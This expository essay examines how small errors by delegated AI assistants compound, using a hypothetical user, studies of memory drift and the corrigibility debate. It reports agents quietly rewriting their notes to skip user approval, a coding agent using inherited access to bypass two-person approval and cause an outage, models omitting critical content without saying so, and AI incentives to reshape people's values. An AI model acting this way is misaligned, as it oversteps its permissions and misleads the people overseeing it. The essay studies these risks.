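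The condition that real assistants most often break is that each learner sees only the last learner's output. Ruth still gives instructions, answers some invitations and occasionally complains. How much this helps depends on how much of the record she supplies. In the earlier example of shrinkage, the assistant moved only halfway from its default of 60 evenings out a year and gave Ruth 80. If it then learns only from its own decisions, it gives her 70 the next year, 65 the year after, and eventually 60. If Ruth makes one decision in ten and the assistant doesn't distinguish her decisions from its own, it settles at about 64. If she makes half the decisions, it settles at about 73. An assistant that learned only from Ruth's decisions would stay at 80 even with the same method of inference, and it could improve on that as her decisions accumulated.

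### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

An assistant's decisions also change the situations it has to deal with later. Researchers have worked out the harm this can do in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. A program that learns from a careful driver sees only examples of driving in the middle of the road. If it drifts toward the edge, it has no example of how to get back.

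Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that standard learning theory assumes a program will face the same mix of cases it trained on, but an imitator's own actions change that mix. Suppose an imitator has a probability ε of going wrong at each step in familiar situations, and gets every later step wrong after its first error. Over T steps, an error spoils about half of them on average, so the expected number of wrong steps is about εT²/2. If ε is 0.1%, the imitator gets about 5 steps wrong in 100, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent, and about 19 wrong in 200.

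Ross and Bagnell proved a worst-case bound on the imitator's extra loss that grows with the square of the number of steps, T. If the program usually recovers within ten steps, its errors grow only in proportion to T, at about ten times the rate expected if errors were independent. The squared growth here comes from errors becoming more frequent, unlike the squared growth in the harm of missed evenings.

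The assistant learned from choices Ruth made when she got three invitations a week. After a year of refusals, she gets one a week, usually from a colleague. The record doesn't show what she does when a friend has stopped calling, because she never used to let that happen. She might have phoned Tomasz and apologized, but an assistant that copies her old behavior will wait for an invitation to answer.

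Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program acts for a while, and the expert then says what she would have done in the situations it reached. The program adds these answers to its examples, retrains and acts again. After enough rounds, errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, provided that some program of the kind being trained can match the expert well in those situations. In their tests, the method beat earlier approaches on two imitation problems and a standard labeling task.

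This suggests that the timing of the assistant's questions matters as much as their frequency. A long questionnaire on the first day covers only the life Ruth had then. A question in the second year, such as whether she would like to get in touch with Tomasz, covers a situation that the assistant helped create and knows little about. The caterer already gets some corrections of this kind if she places one order in ten herself, because she orders based on current prices and stock. However, DAgger assumes that the expert's standard stays fixed, and Ruth's may have changed after two years of quiet evenings.

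*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that can ask before acting and accepts corrections afterwards. It updates its notes only when the user gives feedback, so an action that nobody comments on doesn't become a preference. This removes the most direct way for the agent's past decisions to become evidence about the user. But a second model first discards feedback it considers uninformative, which might include a mild remark such as "I haven't seen Tomasz in ages." The experiments also used language models to simulate users, and a simulated user may answer more reliably than a busy person.

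### What happens in assistants with memory

No study from 2026 follows the whole loop in a real person's life, but several measure parts of it. Cahyono's experiments cover the step from one remark to many later decisions. In them, models applied a stored preference for short answers to questions the user never had in mind. When the user had stated the preference, between 78% and 96% of the answers that dropped a critical item because of it did not mention that anything was missing. When the preference came from notes the model had written itself, the range was 75% to 94%. Users who don't notice an omission won't object to it, and an assistant that treats silence as approval will keep the preference.

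Cahyono tried two repairs with a user who was anxious, preferred brevity and had asked the model to keep things simple. The first was an instruction not to leave out important information, and to say so if it did. This cut the share of answers with an undisclosed gap to between 2% and 8%, but most of the missing content stayed missing. Gemini still omitted a critical item in 58% of answers, down from 68%. The second repair had the model first list the essential points without looking at the user's profile, then write the answer. This restored more of the content in four of the five models. It also reduced the share of value-dependent questions in which DeepSeek chose for the user from 60% to 15%. An assistant could handle invitations similarly, working out how a reply would help or hurt Ruth before consulting its notes about her habits.

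An agent's own past actions can crowd out the user's objections to them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with MemPABench, a simulation in which each agent works with four model-played users for 99 sessions over four months. The agents had to learn 14 preferences about how to help, such as how much to do without asking, and these could differ between work and private life. Each agent's history depends on what it did, so its mistakes become part of its evidence about those preferences.

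In one case, an agent had sent a user an unwanted reminder, and the user had objected. All the memory systems stored the objection. When the agent later had to decide how often to contact the user unprompted, a system that searches old messages by similarity returned the reminder but not the objection, and the agent chose frequent contact again. Across a larger sample, the three search-based memories supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 decisions, compared with 60 of 111 for a memory kept as a single file that the agent reads in full.

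| What the agent had | Correct setting chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Search-based memories | about 50% |
| File memory | 59.2% |
| The user's preference, stated outright | 96–100% |

Four months of experience helped little unless the agent could read its whole file, and even then it did far worse than when it was told the answer. For preferences that differed between contexts or changed over time, most wrong choices matched what the model would have done with no memory. This resembles the convergence to a prior that Griffiths and Kalish describe, but the simpler explanation is that most of these agents never saw the relevant evidence.

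File memory also made agents worse at serving users who wanted different things at work and at home. Agents with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. In about a quarter of these cases, agents with the file applied the setting from one context to the other. Li and colleagues tested preferences about how to help rather than what to choose, so we can't infer much about Ruth's dinners from the exact percentages. The spillover is more worrying for her, because an assistant could easily learn from her office calendar that she declines evening events and apply that to her personal life.

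### Permissions that grow with use

The assistant's authority can grow in the same way as its mistaken picture of Ruth. Suppose she says "just send it" about a reply to a plumber. If the assistant records this in its notes as a general permission to send replies without asking, it will later answer Tomasz without asking her, and Ruth will see even fewer of the decisions she might have corrected.

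Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, looked for such changes in OpenClaw, an agent that keeps long-term notes in files. They ran 70 scripted conversations of 24 turns each, with no malicious instructions, and examined what four models wrote in their notes. Their harm score rises when a change weakens a requirement to ask the user, expands the agent's use of tools or lets it skip checks. The worst possible change to one of the most important files scores 9. After ordinary conversations, the average score ranged from 3.9 for Grok 4.20 to 6.7 for MiniMax M2.7. For three of the models, adding the most effective of four kinds of malicious instruction raised the score by less than 10%.

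The score measures what the models wrote, and Xu and colleagues didn't test how often the new notes led to a harmful action. Some of the scripts also followed patterns likely to weaken the habit of asking. Scores were lower in 50 conversations the researchers built from real users' chats instead, but the risky changes still appeared in all four models. Seven people who checked a sample of changes often rated them less serious than the score indicated.

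Xu and colleagues also built a check that examines each change to the notes before it becomes permanent. The best version brought the average score below 0.15 for every model and cost less than half a cent per conversation, but it rejected between 49% and 61% of the harmless changes. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of discarding them. This could suit Ruth, because she can answer a question such as "Should I remember that you prefer to stay in on weeknights?" once, and her answer will affect hundreds of dinners.

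Deployed agents have also taken authority that a user gave for one purpose and used it for another, as in 44 of the 695 agent failures that Wang and colleagues collected. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. This let it make changes without the required approval from two people, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

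Accumulated drift in behavior accounts for 56 cases, about 8% of the same collection. In 43 of them, a person was involved at every step, so drift doesn't require an agent that acts alone for weeks. Most of these 43 came from what the system had retained from earlier exchanges. For example, ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred, even if they had turned memory off.

### Measured accumulation in documents

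Value-inference errors are hard to add up because nobody has an exact record of what Ruth would have chosen. With documents, researchers can compare the result with the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) does this with DELEGATE-52, a test covering 52 kinds of professional work. A model might split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then, in a new session, merge them in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. The researchers chained ten such round trips, each starting from the previous one's output.

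After these 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19%, Claude 4.6 Opus 27% and GPT 5.4 28%. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the models doing almost no damage to it. Scores after two edits predicted scores after 20 poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT 5 ended at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

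GPT 5.4 lost about 6% of the content in the first two edits and 28% in 20, and in a longer run it lost about 41% in 100. The losses grew more slowly than the number of edits, and much more slowly than in the worst case in imitation learning. About 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lost at least ten points, while many others were nearly perfect. Someone reading the ledger might notice that a tenth of it was missing, so these errors should be easier to catch than forty dinners that were each slightly wrong.

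Microsoft, where the three researchers work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It gives a range of 19% to 34% for strong models and less than 1% for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, which doesn't measure whether users complete their tasks or are satisfied. Products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools, which the experiment's simple set-up lacked. Newer models may also do much better, since OpenAI's models went from preserving 15% of content to preserving 72% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4.

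The models made these errors while carrying out exact instructions, and the right result didn't depend on anyone's values, so DELEGATE-52 doesn't measure how fast an assistant's picture of a person deteriorates. In both cases, though, each step starts from the result of the last one. A firm can protect itself by keeping the original ledger and comparing it with the current version. Ruth's closest equivalent to an original is the choices she made before the assistant took over. If the assistant kept those choices separate from its own, it could compare the two and ask her about the difference, although her old choices become a less reliable guide to what she wants as the years pass.

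## Whether a corrigible assistant repairs small errors when the person is changing too

Ruth's assistant accepts correction, and Christiano expects such an assistant to serve her better over time even if it starts with a rough picture of what she wants. His 2017 essay *Corrigibility* contrasts this kind of assistant with an agent that adopts a slightly wrong picture as its own goal. Suppose Ruth wants 100 evenings out a year and both agents start from a figure of 80. The agent with the fixed goal will keep pursuing 80, and if it helps design its successor, it will give the successor the same goal. The error would then persist, and it may grow if the successor copies the goal imperfectly.

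The corrigible assistant also starts from 80, but only as a guess about what Ruth wants. Even without knowing her tastes well, it can tell that she would like the guess to improve, so it has a reason to look for evidence, tell her what it has assumed and help design a successor that understands her better. The same would be true if it had started from 70 or 130. Christiano concludes that a whole range of mistaken starting guesses, which he calls a "basin of attraction", leads toward acceptable outcomes. Developers only have to get close enough for the assistant to start within that range.

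He compares the usual pessimistic view of AI to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He thinks developers can instead walk along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides guide them back. If he is right, a slight misjudgement about dinners will correct itself. Developers can then treat failures as discrete events and concentrate on preventing errors large enough to stop the assistant seeking correction.

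This only works for a certain kind of corrigibility. An assistant might accept correction only because doing so currently serves its own long-term goals, which happen to resemble Ruth's. Christiano thinks even a slight difference between their goals would then make them adversaries, because an agent set on 80 evenings would lose by letting Ruth change the number. He prefers an "act-based" agent, which follows her short-term preferences, including her preference for being able to correct it. He also admits that this picture is simplified. Some small changes to an AI would still make it stop being corrigible, and a willingness to be corrected that it learned in training could fail in unfamiliar conditions.

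### What the assistant has to predict

Christiano's argument requires the assistant to predict what its principal would object to. One kind of act-based agent, which he calls approval-directed, chooses actions by estimating how happy the principal would be with each one. He argues that predicting objections is easy where it matters most, because an agent that can devise a way to mislead someone has already solved a harder problem than predicting that she would mind. A more capable agent should also predict objections better. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, sums up the idea as an AI that doesn't lie because its supervisors wouldn't want it to, and warns that this sounds much simpler than it is.

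Better prediction doesn't help with Ruth's dinners, because she wouldn't object to any single coffee. Christiano's argument is most convincing for actions that would alarm the principal, such as lying or disabling the off switch, and least reassuring about errors too small for her to notice.

Predicting her reaction to a total, such as only 80 evenings out this year, wouldn't reveal the error either, because the assistant thinks she wants 80 and would predict no objection. It would have to tell her the number and let her react, which a principal who cared about totals would presumably want it to do. The assistant would also have to give answers that inform her, and she would have to ask the right questions or read what it volunteers. The debate that followed Christiano's essay was largely about whether those conditions are enough.

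### The valet and the billionaire

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a valet whose employer, an aging billionaire, is deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will just by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A corrigible valet would choose a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose pictures that fit.

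Armstrong then makes the billionaire harder to serve. In one version, the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. In another, he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underestimates how much his mind has declined and remembers his younger self inaccurately. The valet could try to keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he imagines he used to be. In the last version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. Whatever the valet emphasizes will shape what the billionaire values afterwards, and many different lessons would fit his present vague ideas.

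Armstrong argues that forbidding an AI to lie, threaten or slant the evidence won't protect anyone if it can talk a person into almost anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. A developer would have to judge the AI by where the person ends up, which requires knowing what the person ought to value. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility depends on solving the problem of human values, and adds little once that problem is solved.

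He still thinks weaker forms are useful, and says that at best they could turn an AI's influence over a person from a directed push into a random walk. Over thousands of small decisions, that would be a large improvement, because the steps of a random walk partly cancel out, while pushes in one direction add up.

Christiano replied in the comments that he could ask his AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it said "To get you to believe X", he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would stop. An AI that wanted to avoid this would have to lie and keep its lies consistent through all his follow-up questions. So he thinks a series of such questions could separate an AI that is behaving corrigibly from one that is working hard to deceive him, with no unclear cases in between.

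Ruth's assistant would pass this test. If asked what it was trying to achieve when it wrote to Tomasz, it would truthfully answer that it was trying to reply as Ruth would have. Further questions would reveal no inconsistency, because it has nothing to hide. Armstrong objected that an AI can mislead someone with truthful answers, as can a valet with a hidden purpose who says he is helping his employer write the best will he can. Ruth's assistant would give the same kind of answer without a hidden purpose, so the test would correctly find no deception but leave its error uncorrected.

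Another commenter argued that corrigibility concerns an AI's motives, so Armstrong was wrong to judge it by outcomes. On this view, an AI that steers the billionaire toward charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because he is frugal, but not if it does so because they are easier to assess. Ideally, the AI would describe the ways it could persuade him and ask which he would endorse. Ruth's assistant buys the cheaper present because it thinks she is frugal, so its motive is acceptable on this account, even though her frugality is one of the two things it has wrong.

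### A basin that moves

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, made a similar point in the same comments, using the example of an AI that has no bad motives. The AI openly tells its user that it thinks he should reconsider one of his values, and offers to lay out the arguments on both sides. But it gives some kinds of argument slightly too much weight, and its effort to make its explanations easy to follow also makes them very persuasive. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, and ends up convinced of something wrong.

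Dai then asked whether the user's original or current values define the basin. If corrigibility means serving the user as he was at the start, there is no basin, because nothing pulls the AI back to his original beliefs once it has changed them. If it means serving him as he is now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing him. Christiano answered that it definitely means serving the current user. He agreed that the basin can move, and said the AI should aim to influence people's values in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected on their own.

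The moving basin is easy to put into numbers. Suppose Ruth wants 100 evenings out and her assistant gives her 80. Each month it learns from her reactions and closes a fraction c of the gap, while she gets used to her quieter life and closes a fraction h of it from her side. They eventually agree, and by then Ruth has moved by

20 × h / (c + h)

They meet at 95 evenings if the assistant learns three times as fast as she adapts, and at 85 if she adapts three times as fast as it learns. The gap disappears in both cases, so a survey on whether the assistant understands her would show a perfect match.

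Small errors are likely to follow the second pattern. Ruth complains about a large error, and the assistant learns quickly. When an error is too small for her to notice, she says nothing, so c is close to zero and nearly all the adjustment comes from her.

Dai's main worry was that even small errors about how a person wants her values to develop "could snowball into large amounts of value drift". This requires an error that the assistant keeps making. Suppose Ruth wants 100 evenings, and the assistant always gives her a number halfway between a default of 60 and what she currently wants, so she gets 80. Each year, what she wants moves a fifth of the way toward what she gets. The assistant learns only from what she wants now, so it doesn't treat its own past decisions as evidence about her. After ten years she wants 74 evenings and gets 67. The gap has shrunk from 20 evenings to 7, so the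 assistant appears to understand her much better, although its method has not improved.

How fast people adapt in this way is unknown, and the rates here are only illustrations. Ruth might instead come to value company more because she misses it, and the gap would then widen until she noticed.

Christiano also replied that a corrigible AI can follow Dai's reasoning itself, so it can be cautious about irreversible steps and about changing people's values. He suggested that new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religious belief had done more over the past few centuries than AI will to change people's values in ways they had not endorsed. An aligned AI, he added, at least tries to limit such changes. Dai thought AI would matter more than other technologies, because most dealings between people may eventually pass through it. He also doubted that caution about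 values would be practical if everything else were changing quickly.

Comparing the assistant's influence with other causes is fair, because the assistant is responsible only for the difference it makes to Ruth's tastes. Its caution is less reassuring, because it can be careful only when it recognizes that a decision might change her, and declining one dinner doesn't look like an irreversible commitment or an attempt to alter anyone's values.

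Dai also raised the problem that people often have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the result may depend largely on what the AI does by default. Ruth never decided whether she would like to become someone who prefers a quiet life, so she has no preference to hold the assistant to, and it follows its default.

Dai and Christiano turned out to disagree less than they had seemed to. Dai suggested that protecting people against value drift and helping them well with moral questions were separate problems from making an AI corrigible, and that Christiano gave them lower priority. Christiano agreed, but said he does consider a more general problem important, which is that AI may be better, relative to people, at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks with slow feedback. Friendship is a task with slow feedback. An assistant learns within seconds whether it has booked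 a table, but if it mishandles a friendship, a friend like Tomasz may not stop calling for a year.

### Errors that stop producing complaints

Dai extended the argument in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) by treating a person and her corrigible AI as a single agent. The person may be wrong about her own values. She may not want to hear arguments against her beliefs, or, like many powerful people, she may prefer advisers who agree with her. A corrigible AI would serve those preferences too. For the pair to end up with the right values, there must be a second basin that draws people toward their own true values. But if that basin exists, it would also help AIs that try to learn human values directly, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigible ones.

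One commenter replied to Dai that the basin might be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A system that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning could correct itself as long as its basic ways of thinking were sound, and those are harder to get wrong than particular values. Another commenter described a slippery slope, in which people and AI take a series of steps that each seem sensible at the time but lead somewhere the people at the start would have rejected. Ruth's two years are a small example of this. Dai still thinks the problem is important, and his list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), includes risks that arise between people and AI systems.

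Dai's argument assumes that a person can be wrong about her own values, which not everyone accepts. A more recent critic, Jeremy Gillen, doesn't need that assumption. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he treats the basin as another name for ordinary engineering, in which people test a design and fix what goes wrong. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they can see there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Most of the difficulty is in working out how those conditions differ from the lake. AI developers can often make a fault disappear by training on examples of it, without learning whether they have removed the cause or only the symptom. Gillen expects testing to remove the detectable problems quickly and then "run out of fuel".

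He was writing about AIs that are more capable than people and redesign themselves, and he thinks the approach is almost certain to fail for them. The point about fuel still applies to an assistant that answers invitations, though little of the rest does. In the first month, Ruth corrects the assistant when it signs a message too formally or books a table for the wrong day. After that she stops complaining, and the remaining errors are ones she doesn't notice. Neither she nor the assistant can tell from the lack of complaints whether it has learned what she wants.

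In the comments, a reader asked why there couldn't be a middle ground in which an AI notices and reports a problem as it develops. Gillen agreed that this could happen with gradual changes but thought most of the changes that worried him would be sudden. Ruth's drift is gradual, so on this point the reader's objection is stronger in her case than in the cases that worried Gillen. An assistant that counted refusals could report that her evenings out had fallen from 100 to 80, even if it didn't know whether this was good or bad.

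### Experiments in which people move toward the AI

The case for a moving basin assumes that people shift toward an AI they work with, and experiments have found such shifts in simple judgements. In one experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of twelve faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

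A new set of people first judged groups of faces on their own and showed almost no bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. Their first answers, given before they saw the program's answer for that group, were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last.

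| What people saw after answering | What the researchers told them it was | "More sad" answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| The program's answers | AI | 61.4% |
| The program's answers | A person | 55.3% |
| Other people's answers | AI | 54.6% |

People who saw answers they knew came from other people showed no significant change, averaging 51.5% compared with 50.6% beforehand. So both the program's stronger bias and the label "AI" contributed to the shift. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the program disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

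The program had exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a bias of 3 percentage points, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it called every group sad. If an assistant learns the same way, someone whose choices are inconsistent but lean slightly toward staying in might get an assistant that nearly always declines invitations.

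In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one whose estimates were about 25 points too high. After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, their own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, the effect grew with each block. The noisy algorithm caused no such shift. Its errors were just as large on average but were not consistently too high or too low. People also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them. They reported that the accurate one had influenced them more, though the two effects were equally large.

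Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, and that people changed for the worse only where the AI was biased. So adapting to an AI can help people. If the assistant understood Ruth's needs better than she did, she might learn from it.

These experiments were short and mostly tested judgements with a correct answer. Nobody has shown that people come to want fewer evenings out in the way they come to judge faces as sadder. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, is closer to Ruth's situation. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026), it found that flattering chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the chatbot. An assistant that agreed too readily that Tomasz was being unreasonable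 might therefore leave Ruth less inclined to call him.

### Distortions in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in ordinary use. The researchers analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to classify them without exposing individual users' data. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A footnote extends this to actions that someone else takes on her behalf, which covers Ruth's delegated decisions.

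A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could distort something. They counted a distortion as having occurred only if the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Actualized distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
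| Actualized distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Actualized distortion of value judgements | None detected |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

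In the cases of actualized action distortion, people typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and then regretted it. Some felt that "it wasn't me". These people recognized the error quickly, as Christiano's argument requires, but most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret.

Finding no distorted value judgements is weak evidence that none occur. The method can detect one only if the user recognizes it and mentions it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may never do either. Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realize it only years later. Some distorted value judgements did appear in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, and users gave them a thumbs-up far less often than average.

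Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. An assistant that learned from such ratings would have little reason to change, and an approval-directed one might correctly predict that its user would be pleased. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. However, the people who rated conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

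Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions compound. A person who acts on values that aren't hers ends up in situations that reflect those values, and may gradually, without noticing, stop living in circumstances that suit her. This describes Ruth exactly, but they did not measure it, because they examined each conversation separately.

The low rates are therefore hard to interpret for one person over several years. If every conversation had an independent 0.018% chance of an actualized action distortion, someone with 1,000 conversations would have a 16% chance of at least one. The true figure for most people is probably lower, because these cases tend to involve people who are vulnerable or heavily dependent on the AI. But this calculation counts only incidents that are visible in a single conversation. The study's most severe category for actions describes a user who hands over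 many decisions in many areas of life, as Ruth has done. A classifier that read only the exchange about Tomasz, a minor scheduling request, would probably flag nothing.

### Which Ruth is the standard?

Christiano's choice of the current user has consequences that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out formally. A reward function gives each outcome a score, and most alignment methods assume that a person has one that stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and let the AI's actions change it. The total score for a sequence of T steps is then

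U = R(outcome 1; θ₁) + R(outcome 2; θ₂) + … + R(outcome T; θ_T)

where θ stands for the state of mind from which someone judges a step. The formula doesn't determine whose state of mind to use, and the choice can reverse the verdict.

Suppose the assistant gives Ruth 80 evenings out a year for three years. She wants 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and 80 in the third. Without the assistant, she would have wanted 100, 98 and 96. Four of the standards Carroll and colleagues compare would count her missing evenings as follows.

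| Who judges | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she was at the start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Ruth as she would have become without the assistant | 20 | 18 | 16 | 54 |
| Ruth as she is each year | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the person's final preferences, the assistant never made a mistake. Carroll and colleagues warn that this standard gives an AI the most freedom to change people, because their earlier objections don't count. They think chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement.

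Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment can reward an AI for changing the person, even though it seems fairer. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea, so the first one scores −100, but it also converts him, and each later one scores +100. The total is positive from the third step onward, so a system that plans that far ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases where the change can't be undone. If the person would be easier to satisfy on average after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change them.

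Christiano's act-based agent would avoid converting Bob, because it considers what he wants now and doesn't let his later approval outweigh his present objection. It is similar to an AI that meets the standard Carroll and colleagues call myopic, which looks only one step ahead. They show that such a system can still do harm when the benefit comes first and the harm later. Their example is clickbait, which people enjoy once but which makes them trust the site less. Declining a dinner also gives Ruth an easy evening now but does her some harm later. A shortsighted assistant would miss that harm unless her present wishes included keeping her friends and it connected that wish with the dinner.

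Holding the assistant to Ruth's original wishes would make the drift visible, but she may change for good reasons. She might have a baby, or discover that she only went out so often because she was lonely, and the assistant would keep booking dinners. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Following someone's original wishes can also make them unhappy. In another example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

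Comparing Ruth with who she would have become without the assistant fits the question of what the assistant is responsible for. But nobody can observe who she would have become, and using that as the standard would rule out changes for the better that only the assistant made possible. Choosing one correct set of values for her in advance brings back Armstrong's problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or makes an AI so cautious that it may do nothing.

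Their own proposal is among the cautious ones. It allows an AI to act only if every version of the person that could result would find the outcome at least as good as having no AI. The caterer's case easily meets this condition, since no version of her wants to pay more for the same flour. Most of Ruth's shopping and travel meets it too. The condition fails for her invitations, because after growing used to staying in, she wants different things than she did when she set up the assistant.

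Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such conflicts. A friend who noticed that Ruth had stopped going out would probably mention it and ask whether she was happy about it. Her assistant could do the same if it kept the target of 100 evenings that she wrote down at the start. It would show her the target, the current number and the invitations it had declined, and ask whether she wanted this change. Even if she said yes, she would be judging the whole change, which she never had the chance to do while the assistant was declining invitations one at a time.

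## From one person to organizations and cultures

The model behind Ruth's assistant also answers invitations for other people, perhaps millions. Each assistant keeps notes on its own principal, but they all start from the same defaults, so a bias that hardly affects Ruth can have a large combined effect across everyone. Errors that matter to her may not show up in that total.

Suppose 10,000 caterers use the same model, and each makes 10,000 purchases a year. The model overspends by $0.05 on every purchase for every caterer. Each assistant has also misread its own caterer, typically by $0.20 a purchase, with some spending too much and others too little. Each purchase also has the usual $2 of noise.

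| Source of error | Effect on one caterer's year | Effect on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias that all the assistants share | $500 | $5 million |
| Misreading of a particular caterer | about $2,000 | about $200,000 |
| Noise | about $200 | about $20,000 |

For one caterer, the assistant's misreading of her in particular matters four times as much as the shared bias. Added up across all the customers, the shared bias is 25 times as large as what remains of the personal misreadings, because those mostly cancel while the shared bias grows in proportion to the number of customers.

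### How a 1% tilt can decide an outcome

Two equally good grocery chains serve a city of a million households, and an AI assistant places each household's weekly order. The assistants ought to split the orders evenly, but their shared model slightly favors one chain and gives it 51%. A typical household then places 26.5 orders a year with that chain instead of 26, when chance alone would move the number by three or four. Across the city, the favored chain gains 520,000 orders a year, when chance would typically shift only about 3,600.

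If an order is worth $50 and a chain keeps a quarter of that after paying for the goods and delivery, the other chain loses $6.5 million. It was earning only $26 million before that, a 2% profit on sales of $1.3 billion. If it raises prices to recover the loss, the assistants will have a real reason to prefer its rival. Real agents can differ by far more than 1%. One model, for example, chose the fitness watch almost twice as often as two others did.

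In hiring, a small bias has its largest effect near the cut-off. Suppose a model scores job applicants, with an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and employers interview the top 1%. The model takes 1% off the score of anyone with a career break, although these applicants are equally good. A recruiter comparing two people would hardly notice a difference of one point, but of every 10,000 applicants with a career break, 77 get an interview instead of 100. The other 23 could try elsewhere if only one employer used the model, but employers that share it would all turn them down.

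The habit of returning invitations can amplify a tilt. Suppose that one dinner in twenty starts from a fresh invitation and the other nineteen return an earlier one. Each lost dinner then also removes the return invitation it would have led to, and the one after that. If everyone's assistant declines 1% of the dinners its principal would have accepted, there are about 17% fewer dinners in the long run. Ruth's assistant turns down very few of the dinners she misses, and she never hears of the rest because nobody invites her to them.

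She would also find it harder to notice any change. A person who goes out less than her friends may wonder why, but if their assistants have the same tilt as hers, they go out less too. A caterer who compares her costs with her competitors' has the same difficulty if they all use the same model.

The tilt could also reach later models. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a loop in which models learn from records of human behavior that earlier models have influenced. Developers can filter out AI-written text, but that doesn't remove the influence from text people wrote themselves after years of following an AI's suggestions. The loop resembles the chain of learners in which each learned from the last, except that a whole population supplies the evidence. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that the loop's long-run effects are unknown,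 and that studies have not yet shown how widely people let AI make consequential decisions for them.

### Small decisions and shared algorithms

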